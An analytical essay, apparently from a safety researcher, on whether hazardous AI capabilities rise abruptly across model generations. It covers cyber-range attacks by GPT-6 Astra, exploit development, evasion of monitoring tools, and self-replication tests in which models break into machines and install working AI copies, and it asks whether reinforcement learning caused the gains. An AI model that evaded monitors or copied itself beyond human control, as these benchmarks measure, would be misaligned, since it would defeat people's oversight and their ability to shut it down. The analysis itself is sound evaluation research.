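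Refusals probably don't explain Sol's failure, because AISI disabled the cyber safeguards on all three models, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI also found that a mistake in the range's router had given the models more access than intended. Sol presumably had the same advantage, unless AISI ran it on a different build of the range.

Neither AISI's abstract nor the press coverage gives Sol's number of runs or its limits on time and tokens. The number of runs hardly matters, because even if Sol had only three and the two models were equally able, one model would have all three failures and the other all eleven successes only about one time in 364.

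The limits matter more because they can change which generation shows the jump. According to Thesis9, AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Astra's results show that if AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least half of its runs, while GPT-6.2 Astra would have completed at least half. Part of the improvement that AISI found between Sol and GPT-6 Astra would then have appeared one generation later.

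A token limit could have had the same effect. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost the same, its median run used roughly 190 million, well above the 100 million that AISI allowed on The Last Ones. OpenAI describes Astra as much more token-efficient than Sol, so Sol might have needed even more. To rule out a token limit as the cause of Sol's failure, AISI would have to show that Sol had stopped making progress before its runs ended.

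### How hard the network really was

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real network with the same design. Its security software worked automatically, but no person or AI responded to alarms. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections that didn't work well on the simulated machines, including Credential Guard, which isolates stored login secrets. This may be important because the goal was to recover a form of a password. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

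The router mistake let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying the models began "from a position of assumed compromise", meaning they started as if an attacker already had a foothold, although they still had no passwords. AISI plans to fix this and test two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

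The result is therefore good evidence of what a model can do after a network has been breached, but weaker evidence of whether it can breach one itself. The network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that builds up in most organisations. This gave the models less to search but also removed some weaknesses that attackers usually rely on.

If both models faced the same range, none of these conditions can by itself explain why GPT-6 Astra succeeded where Sol failed. But they could have determined whether the test showed a jump. With the router fixed and every protection on, Astra might have failed too, and AISI would have recorded two failures despite the same difference in ability.

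Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up. But he said it did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, Infosecurity Magazine reports. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. This seems fair, because attackers can look for organisations where no one is watching the alarms.

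The low costs cover only the tokens. OpenAI sells its public models with the safeguards that AISI had disabled, so an outsider who wanted to run such an attack for $168 would first have to get past those safeguards or gain approval for the less restricted version.

### What changed between Sol and Astra

Irregular's tests of the same two models provide the best evidence about the cause. Sol had already come close to Astra's perfect scores on separate network and exploitation tasks. But on the end-to-end CyScenarioBench, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before.

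Compounding across steps can account for a rise of this size. Suppose a scenario has six network steps and six exploitation steps, and Sol succeeds at each as often as it did on the separate tasks (94% and 85% of the time). It would complete (0.94 × 0.85)^6, or 26%, of its runs, close to the actual 27%. To complete 59% of runs, a model would need to succeed at each step about 96% of the time on average.

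The same arithmetic predicts that Astra, with perfect scores on both kinds of task, should have completed every scenario. It failed about four times in ten. The scenarios must require things that the separate tasks don't test well, such as choosing between plans or noticing that an earlier conclusion was wrong. Astra could have improved at those too. (It hardly improved at evasion, so evasion is unlikely to be the reason for the rise.)

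A reliability gain as large as the one on CyScenarioBench would probably not have been enough to produce the result on Zero Energy. If Sol had AISI's usual ten runs there, its failures would still be compatible with a true success rate of 26%. Assuming a constant hazard rate, the rise in success from 27% to 59% on CyScenarioBench means that the hazard rate fell by about three fifths. The same fall on Zero Energy would have raised a 26% success rate to 58%. At that success rate, a model would complete eleven runs out of eleven about once in 400 tries.

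This calculation treats two quite different tests as if they measured the same thing, and CyScenarioBench's average may combine scenarios that Sol always solved with others that it never solved. But the calculation favours Sol on every uncertain point except the budget, and compounding still falls well short.

FrontierCyber, another of Irregular's tests, also suggests that Astra gained more than general reliability. Its challenges use real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Sol solved 34 of the 226 and Astra solved 86.

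| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |

Sol did about equally well at all three difficulty levels. Astra gained 49 points on the easy challenges but only 15 on the medium ones. If it had become more reliable by the same amount everywhere, its scores should also have been similar across the levels. Many of the easy challenges may have required something that Sol lacked and Astra had. Irregular reports that Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that Sol did not identify, including one in a widely used database system. The ability to find such flaws could be part of what Sol lacked, although the scores don't show how many challenges depended on it.

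AISI reported that both Astra models treated the Zero Energy network as an open research problem. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on cryptography and operating system internals. According to Help Net Security, AISI had seen nothing like this on its earlier ranges.

The earlier ranges didn't require original research, however, because models could follow a planted route. Its absence there therefore doesn't show that older models were incapable of it. Mythos Preview had already carried out an exploit plan on ExploitBench that two specialists had dismissed as too complex. The most informative comparison would be with Sol's runs on Zero Energy. Sol lacked reliability if it also formed and tested hypotheses but lost track after a few hours, and it lacked the ability to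 do research if it kept applying standard techniques that didn't work.

AISI could also give Sol one of Astra's discoveries and let it continue, much as OpenAI gave o3 code for part of an attack in 2025. If Sol then finished the range, that would indicate that discovery was the missing component.

On current evidence, new problem-solving ability seems the better explanation for Zero Energy, while a reliability gain is enough to explain CyScenarioBench. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice because an experiment is useful only if the model remembers its result and acts on it, and GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted almost two days. A model may be able to form good hypotheses for some time before it can work long enough to benefit from them.

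Efficiency may also have contributed. Irregular found that Astra's successful runs on FrontierCyber cost substantially less than Sol's, at the same price per token. A more efficient model can test more ideas before it reaches a limit, so it might run experiments where the older model ran out of budget before trying any.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI had recognised the change three months before AISI published. In August it rated Sol as High, the level below Critical, and said it could not rule out a Critical rating for the forthcoming Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

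OpenAI based much of the decision on Astra's ability to find and exploit flaws. The evidence included its results on ExploitBench and expert-led assessments in which it attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

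That evidence mainly concerns the zero-day exploit part of the threshold. Zero Energy is closer to the other part, which covers novel end-to-end attacks, and Thesis9 reports that AISI considers Zero Energy's results support for the Critical rating for that reason.

Irregular concluded more cautiously that the capabilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. It tested real products, and Astra failed every challenge in its hardest tier. "Hardened" covers a wide range, and a simulated network with some protections off and nobody responding to alarms is probably towards the easier end. Even so, OpenAI's threshold doesn't require a model to defeat the best-protected targets, and OpenAI's assessments of the browser and operating system didn't depend on Zero Energy.

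Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the model's safeguards, and initially limited advanced security work to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden security help, compared with 59% for Sol.

OpenAI agents running ExploitGym had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The security company MindFort dates the break-in to July 2026. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved, so a model could do real damage without being able to solve Zero Energy.

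## Hazardous skills that rose slowly or not at all

A list of jumps can't show how common jumps are, because a model that takes over a hardened network makes the news, while one that scores about the same as its predecessor usually doesn't. Suppose evaluators compare two adjacent generations on 200 hazardous tasks and find 10 jumps. If they publicise every jump but only a tenth of the other results, readers will see 10 jumps among 29 results, or 34%, when the true share is 5%.

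The choice of tests also makes jumps look more common. Evaluators replace tests that models have mastered with harder ones, as AISI did when it built Zero Energy. The most useful replacement is a test that the best current model narrowly fails, but the next model is also most likely to pass that kind of test. Secrecy may make jumps look less common, because AISI withholds details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse and some jumps may never become public.

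### Generations without a jump

GPT-5.6 Sol, from the generation before GPT-6 Astra, brought little change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* rated it only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. Sol found and exploited unknown flaws in real products, but GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe of them, so Irregular did not consider this a new threshold. Sol's successes cost about the same as GPT-5.5's, or slightly more.

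Irregular tested Sol again when it assessed Astra. The table shows average success rates on its separate tasks from both reports.

| Kind of task | GPT-5.5 | Sol, first report | Sol, second report | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 100% | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 92% | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 54% | 56% | 51% | 52% |

Sol's scores fell by four to six points between the reports, perhaps because Irregular changed the tasks or the agent. The differences between Sol and GPT-5.5 are smaller, at one or two points, so they are not evidence of any change in ability.

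Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as "only modestly above" Mythos Preview on exploit development, although far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. Only two months separated the two Mythos models, so a small gain is unsurprising. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5's ability to automate AI research was on the expected trend. It judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to make novel chemical or biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Models can therefore get closer to a threshold over several generations while the official judgment stays the same.

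Some large gains are not jumps. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives AISI's success rates on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks: 52.4% for GPT-5.4, 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. (AISI's first report on Mythos Preview gave 73%.) GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 already succeeded about half the time, so no later score could have counted as a jump.

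### Evasion, the hardest targets and persuasion

Irregular's evasion tasks require a model to avoid detection by existing security and monitoring tools. Scores stayed between 51% and 56% across three OpenAI models. Astra gained only one point over Sol, even though evasion, unlike the other two kinds of task, left plenty of room for improvement.

The average may hide changes on individual tasks. According to Irregular, Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. Sol and GPT-5.5 had each solved all 22 at least once. Both challenges that Astra never solved must have involved evasion, because it succeeded every time on the other two kinds of challenge. If the challenges and the number of attempts were the same, Astra did worse than Sol on the two evasion challenges it never solved and slightly better on others.

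Neither Sol nor Astra solved any challenges in Elite, FrontierCyber's hardest tier. Two scores of zero are weaker evidence of stagnation than 51% followed by 52%, because Astra could have got much further than Sol without reaching the goal. Irregular also adjusts its difficulty estimates after seeing what models achieve. If it moved solved challenges into easier tiers, the Elite tier would stay unsolved however capable models became. But Irregular groups the published results by predicted difficulty, so this may not have happened.

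AISI found a similar pattern in biology. By 2025 models had improved enough to find the genetic sequences needed to design plasmids, small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering, but they still struggled to produce a complete design.

Persuasion is the clearest case of a gradual rise. AISI measured how far people's political views shifted after they talked with models of different sizes, and the shift grew with the amount of computation used in training. AISI found that extra training aimed at persuasion had a larger effect than size, with the most effective kinds adding about two to three percentage points for two open models. AISI assumed a straight-line trend for the effect of size, so its analysis can't rule out a modest jump.

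### Self-replication

A self-replicating system can set up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. It would be hard to shut down because people would have to find every copy. AISI's *RepliBench*, a test introduced in 2025, divides this ability into four parts: obtaining the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining money or computing power, starting a working copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running beyond human control.

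AISI first tested seven models. The best model had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups, but on only nine when tested on the hardest versions. The models were good at using cloud providers' websites, but they all failed a simulated identity check, and they struggled to set up lasting copies from scratch or get past realistic protections around the weights.

AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers a longer period using 11 of the 20 groups. The best model from early 2023 scored below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models scored above 60%, an average gain of about two points a month. AISI plots other models between those dates and describes a clear upward trend, so the rise seems to have been spread over several generations. AISI doesn't name the models, so it is hard to tell how much any one generation contributed.

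Scores on the four parts improved unevenly. In the third quarter of 2025, the best scores were 84% for obtaining computing power, 80% for obtaining weights, 70% for keeping a copy running and 46% for starting one. If a single model had all four scores and the parts were independent, it would complete the whole sequence about 22% of the time. AISI treats failure on the parts as more useful evidence than success, because a model that can't do them probably can't replicate. It doesn't claim that a model that passes every part could replicate in practice. *SOCK* (2025), a separate benchmark with five tasks, also found significant obstacles to lasting replication.

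An end-to-end test by Palisade Research gave much more abrupt results. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) had models break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and install a working copy of an AI model there. The table excludes runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Released | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
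| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 took three months and was close to a jump, although the starting rate of 16% is a little high to count as near-total failure. OpenAI's models started closer to zero, but OpenAI released other models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, so that rise may have taken more than one generation. GPT-5.4 also refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so an ordinary user would have seen a much lower success rate.

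All the models were good at breaking in, and they differed mainly in whether they could then set up the copy. Models also did worst on that part of RepliBench in 2025. The two results are consistent if the average score rose steadily while one lagging skill kept models from finishing the whole task. Checking this would require RepliBench scores for the newer models, but TakeoverBench's *RepliBench* page, which tracks public results, had not been updated for 13 months as of spring 2026.

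Palisade's test was much easier than real self-replication. The target had one simple flaw and no defences. The Claude and GPT models copied an open model whose files were already on the machine they started from, so they didn't have to steal their own weights. They also didn't have to keep the copy hidden.

### What a count of jumps would need

No published study appears to follow many hazardous tasks across many model generations and report what share of the changes were abrupt. Epoch AI's security index comes closest, but it gives each model a single combined score and mostly measures how well models build exploits. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more fields, but many of its charts show only the best score so far.

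To count jumps usefully, researchers would need to fix a list of tasks before seeing any results, including some they expected models to fail for years. They would test every generation under the same conditions and look for jumps only where the older model had nearly always failed. They would also need a numerical definition of a jump, such as a rise from below 5% to at least 50%, and a rule for what counts as one task. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview could account for as many as 18 jumps if each flaw counted separately, but at most one if the whole benchmark counted as one task.

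Each model would need many runs. Suppose the success rate on a task rises gradually, from 20% to 40%. With ten runs each, the older model has an 11% chance of no successes, and the newer one has a 37% chance of at least five. About 4% of such tasks would therefore appear to show a jump. If all 200 tasks in the earlier example improved this way, the researchers would report about eight false jumps. With 30 runs per model and the same cut-offs, they would have about a 70% chance of reporting no false jumps.

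Even unlimited test runs might not be enough if researchers tested only one model per generation. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes earlier findings that models of the same size may solve a task reliably or fail it entirely, depending on the random numbers used to start training. Larger models are more likely to succeed. If 20% of training runs produced a skill in one generation and 40% did in the next, comparing one model from each generation would show the skill appearing 32% of the time and disappearing 12%.

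That paper's experiments used models with at most 410 million parameters, so luck may matter less for the largest models. Developers are unlikely to train a frontier model several times to find out. Counting abrupt falls as well as rises would be a cheaper check, because luck should produce some of both.

### What the slow cases may have in common

A skill might be less likely to jump if it involves an active opponent, physical work, or a goal that is hard to check automatically. This hypothesis is based on only a few cases, which are not a random sample. It also can't explain why Sol improved so little over GPT-5.5, since Astra later made large gains on some of the same tests.

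The argument that models improve more slowly against an active opponent rests mainly on evidence about evasion. Irregular found that Sol was weak at concealing its own activity and did worse when it had to decide quickly. Models improved much more on AISI's cyber ranges, where nobody responded to alarms.

A defender could keep scores low even as a model's skills other than evasion improved. Increasing the success rate per step from 97% to 99% raises the chance of completing a 32-step attack from 38% to 72%. If each step also carries a 5% chance that a defender detects and stops the model, the same improvement raises that chance only from 7% to 14%. To raise it much further, the model would have to get better at avoiding detection. The evasion tests provide only limited evidence, however, because Irregular's tasks used existing monitoring tools, which don't adapt to an attacker as people can.

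There is even less evidence that the need for physical work explains slow progress, and it comes mainly from the trial in which AI did not help more novices complete laboratory tasks. The difficulty of checking results could explain slow progress in persuasion, which researchers can measure only by recruiting people. But it is a poor explanation for evasion, since a program can easily record whether a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Models also improved more gradually at finding software flaws than at exploiting them, even though many flaws cause a crash that a program can detect.

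The way researchers measure these skills seems to explain most of the slow cases better than the skills themselves do. AISI reports persuasion as an average change in people's views and self-replication as an average over many tasks, and such averages can hide jumps. Self-replication looked gradual on RepliBench but abrupt in Palisade's end-to-end test. Evasion seems to be the main exception, because its average barely moved.

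AISI could test the effect of an opponent by running Sol and Astra on Zero Energy again with a security team responding to alarms. If defenders stopped Astra in most runs, that would support the hypothesis. AISI would also have to record how far each model got before the team noticed it, because if both models scored zero, AISI could learn little from the scores about whether Astra was harder to catch.

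## Reinforcement learning as a common cause

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models, is an obvious candidate for a shared cause of the jumps. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Reinforcement learning may have taught models to plan, correct their own errors and persist with long tasks. Many hazardous tasks require all three, so one change in training could have removed the main obstacle in several fields at once.

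The claim that reinforcement learning caused the jumps has two versions. The first is that the arrival of reasoning models caused them, so the jumps should fall between a developer's last non-reasoning model and its first reasoning model. The second is that developers kept expanding and improving reinforcement learning, and that this caused the later jumps. The second version could explain a jump between two reasoning models, but it is harder to test because developers publish little about what they changed.

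### How the training works

Developers had already used reinforcement learning to make chatbots' answers fit human ratings. To train a reasoning model, they instead have it practise on problems whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives an unusually detailed public account of this method. It reports that the company first trained a model called R1-Zero this way, without showing it any human examples of reasoning.

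At each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. A program checked the answers, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against a set of tests. The algorithm then compared each answer with the others in its group, using a quantity called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which is 1.73 for the right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. The algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the text of the first attempt and less likely to produce that of the other three, within limits on how far the model can change in one update.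 If three attempts are right, each has an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one has −1.73.

When reinforcement learning compares a group of attempts at the same problem, the model learns nothing if every attempt fails, because none is better than the others. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will succeed at least once in about 15% of groups of 16 attempts. At a success rate of 0.01%, only about one group in 625 contains a success.

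Reinforcement learning could make a skill improve suddenly. A few early successes make further successes more likely, which gives the model more to learn from. A skill that one generation narrowly failed to learn might become reliable in the next because a slightly better starting model succeeded often enough during training to learn it.

Since the program checks only the final answer, training reinforces any habit that tends to produce right answers, such as checking one's work. DeepSeek counted words like "mistake", "verify" and "wait" in R1-Zero's answers and found that they became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first and spiked after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, and performance jumped. Some of the change may therefore have come from the higher length limit.

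Counting words that signal error correction is also a crude way to measure it. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026), a small reasoning model used such words half as often after more reinforcement learning, but it was about as accurate on the problems it could finish both before and after the training.

### Models with and without the training

The best test of the claim is to compare models that differ only in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly meet this condition because DeepSeek built both on the same base model, a model pre-trained on ordinary text and given no later training. DeepSeek also lists scores for two OpenAI models.

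| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 9.3% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 49.9% | 75.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) | 36.2% | 65.9% | 32.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 38.8% | 48.9% |

The comparison between DeepSeek's V3 and R1 is imperfect because V3 had some reinforcement learning of its own and R1 also learned from written examples. R1-Zero better isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, and its score on the AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Part of that rise may have come from learning to give answers in the required form.

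The comparison between the OpenAI models is weaker, because DeepSeek's table doesn't show that GPT-4o and o1 share a base model. Some of o1's lead could come from better pre-training.

The large gains are in mathematics and programming puzzles. In software engineering, R1 gained only seven points over V3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, outscored both R1 and o1 with 50.8%. DeepSeek says it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing each attempt takes too long. R1 also couldn't use tools.

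Breaking into a network is more like software engineering than a mathematics competition, because it involves long practical work with tools. Learning to reason at length may therefore not help much with hazardous tasks until a model has also practised that kind of work. This would explain why o1 solved only 13% of OpenAI's professional contest tasks.

Users can turn Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking on or off without changing the model, which allows a different comparison. In Justen's biology tests, extended reasoning usually raised the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, while prompting models to work step by step made little difference. That suggests the training matters, not just the instruction to reason. But the model keeps what it learned in training when the thinking is off, so this comparison may understate the training's effect.

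### The timing

AISI estimates that the doubling time for security tasks has been 4.7 months since reasoning models emerged. This estimate doesn't depend on any one model, since AISI got between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out each in turn. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks for models from o1-preview onwards.

These figures show rapid progress since reasoning models arrived, but they do not show that the arrival of these models caused it. AISI made its slower estimate of eight months in November 2025, more than a year after o1-preview, so the two estimates cannot be used to compare progress before and after reasoning models.

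In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its general index of capabilities has risen about 90% faster since April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released. This timing is evidence against the claim, but only weak evidence, because if scores had jumped in September 2024 and then risen faster, a trend made of two connected lines would probably still bend before September.

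Two of the hazardous cases also came too early for this explanation, because GPT-4 had exploited known vulnerabilities and Gemini 1.5 Pro had outperformed the median virologist before OpenAI released o1-preview.

Other gains came too late for the arrival of reasoning models to explain them. About a year and a half after o1-preview, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even AISI's faster trend. If reinforcement learning was responsible, developers must have used more of it or used it better.

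### Whether the training adds ability or sharpens it

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most influential challenge to the idea that reinforcement learning creates new abilities. It compared trained models with the models they started from. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

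Yue and colleagues also tracked a model during training. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell. They concluded that the training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and can make it unable to find others.

With so many attempts, a base model might guess some answers correctly. To check this, the researchers read its solutions to 25 problems that it had solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one solution used valid reasoning. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did extend the range of problems the trained model could solve.

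Later work casts some doubt on how common this reversal is. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, re-tested nine public models, counting a reversal only if the trained model was clearly ahead with few attempts and clearly behind with many. Under the usual limits on answer length, only one model met this standard, narrowly, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of models tested. The limits also distort the comparison, because the starting models ran out of tokens more often than the trained ones.

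Chen Yang raised the token limit to about 32,000 and used 1,060 new competition problems. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters then fell behind their starting model at somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts, but two with 7 billion parameters did not.

ProRL-1.5B, one of the two that fell behind, came from a project often cited against Yue's conclusion. Liu and colleagues, who developed it, reported in 2025 that much longer training does expand the set of problems a model can solve, most of all where the starting model is weak. Chen Yang's result shows that longer training doesn't guarantee this, but competition mathematics may not be where ProRL's starting model was weakest.

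Average scores don't show how unevenly the training affects individual problems. ProRL's starting model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Across problems, Chen Yang traces the losses to 2 to 3% of those the starting model could solve. On most of these, the trained model gave the same wrong answer every time.

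Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, suggests that a model could lose a solution if right answers are rare, because they may disappear before training has sampled and reinforced them often enough. This fits the advantage formula, under which the model learns nothing from a group with no successes.

Shan Yang's main study compares 20 trained models with their starting models on physics and mathematics to find what improves when a model has only one attempt. Where the starting model often ran out of tokens, most of the change came from whether models finished within the token limit. Where it had enough tokens, the trained model was right more often on problems the starting model could sometimes solve. Newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test. However, all 20 starting models could already reason at length, so the study measures the effect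 of further training, not the effect of first turning a model into a reasoning model.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, agrees with Yue and puts the claim more bluntly, but its evidence is thin. After training, its model's success rate rose by 2.1 points with one attempt per problem and fell from 66.7% to 63.3% with 64 attempts. Those two percentages match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop may come from a single problem.

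The best evidence that training can add ability comes from a task closer to programming. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a model that writes precise specifications of what a program should do. With 256 attempts at each problem, the trained model solved 96.3% and its starting model 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. The starting model solved fewer problems with 256 attempts than the trained model did with eight. The gap was narrowing as attempts increased, so the starting model might have solved some of the 33, but only with far more attempts.

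Yue and colleagues suggested that training a model to act in an environment over many turns might overcome the limit they found. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this with a small model that answered questions by searching a set of documents (*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, 2026). They used 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, and gave the model 64 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved five questions it had not solved before training and failed one it had solved before.

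Zhai and colleagues call this a genuine expansion of ability, but the evidence is weak. If the training had no effect, a split at least that favourable would occur about 11% of the time. On mathematics problems, where the model had no search tool and no relevant training, it gained three and lost three. There is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning did better than training on expert examples of the same questions, after which the model gained three questions and lost seven.

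In small models, reinforcement learning seems mainly to sharpen existing abilities in mathematics, though it may add some new ability on tasks that involve tools or code. None of the trained models in these comparisons had more than 32 billion parameters. Companies train much larger models on many more kinds of task, so their results could differ in either direction.

### Why sharpening can still cause a jump

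Sharpening alone can make a model succeed often at a task it used to fail almost every time. If the success rate rises from 1% to 50%, the average number of attempts needed for one success falls from 100 to 2. At about $10 an attempt, the cost falls from $1,000 to $20. Because the attacker makes fewer attempts, they also trigger far fewer alarms.

The effect is even larger on tasks with many steps, because the gains compound. If training raises a model's success rate on each step of a five-step attack from 10% to 90%, the model goes from completing the attack once in 100,000 attempts to completing it 59% of the time.

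Before training, a model given 256 attempts at the whole attack would almost certainly fail every time, but given 256 attempts at each step separately, it would complete every step at least once. Researchers who tested only the separate steps would conclude that training had added nothing, while those who tested the whole attack would see an ability that looked entirely new. Evidence that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing ability is therefore compatible with it having caused jumps on end-to-end tasks.

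### What is known about Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to develop exploits, according to Carlini and colleagues. They attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at fixing flaws.

If the statement is accurate, a developer can produce a jump in a hazardous skill without aiming for it. But it doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the jump, because it doesn't explain how Anthropic achieved the general improvements. It also doesn't rule out practice on related tasks as a cause, such as finding and fixing flaws, which Anthropic had deliberately worked on for Sonnet 4.5.

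OpenAI says even less about Astra's training. In its launch announcement, it credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together, but doesn't say how much each contributed or whether it trained Astra directly on exploit development.

Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol varied between tests, which suggests more than a uniform improvement in coding. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra scored 88.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.9%. On two coding tests, Astra was barely ahead on DeepSWE (74.1% to 72.7%) but well ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (57.9% to 37.3%). This variation could reflect targeted training, or just how much room each test left for improvement.

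### Rival causes

Larger pre-training is the most serious alternative explanation. Anthropic's larger models did better on ExploitBench. A larger model has more knowledge of software and might make fewer mistakes at every step, even if its reinforcement learning was no better.

Pre-training and reinforcement learning also depend on each other. DeepSeek concluded that its base model already had much of the potential that reinforcement learning brought out. If better pre-training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 1%, over 90 times as many groups of 16 attempts will contain a success to learn from. The same reinforcement learning could then fail in one generation and work in the next, and the improvement could not be cleanly attributed to either kind of training.

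Training in tool use could also explain several of the jumps. Fang and colleagues thought GPT-3.5 was much worse than GPT-4 at using tools, and OpenAI attributed part of o3's improvement to better tool use. This explanation overlaps with the main claim because developers now often teach tool use by reinforcement learning. It is an alternative to that claim only if practice with tools contributed to the jumps and learning to reason at length didn't.

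Developers could separate these causes better than anyone else, because they can keep checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. They could run both on the same hazardous tasks, with the same tools and many attempts at each. If the earlier checkpoint sometimes succeeded, the training had improved an existing ability. If it never did, they could test the individual steps to see whether the training had made the model more reliable at them or taught it one it couldn't do before. Repeating this with the previous generation would show how much of the improvement between generations was already there after pre-training.

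### The claim applied to each case

The table separates the arrival of reasoning models from later increases in the reinforcement learning used to train them. "Supported" means there is evidence for the explanation, not that it is established.

| Change | Arrival of reasoning models | Later growth in the training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, known vulnerabilities | Excluded | Excluded |
| o1 to o3, hacking contests | Excluded | Supported |
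| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5, simulated networks | Possible | Possible |
| First models to pass the median virologist | Excluded | Excluded |
| Later gains in virology | Supported | Possible |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, self-replication | Excluded | Possible |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, exploit development | Excluded | Possible |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, hardened network | Excluded | Possible |

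The two early cases show that large gains don't require this kind of training. GPT-4's jump on known vulnerabilities is the more important case, because performance on virology tasks improved gradually.

The capture-the-flag contests best support the claim. A program can check whether a model has found the flag, so the tasks suit reinforcement learning. o3 also improved by similar amounts at every level of difficulty, which is consistent with better planning and error correction. The evidence is still indirect, because o3 may also have had a better base model than o1.

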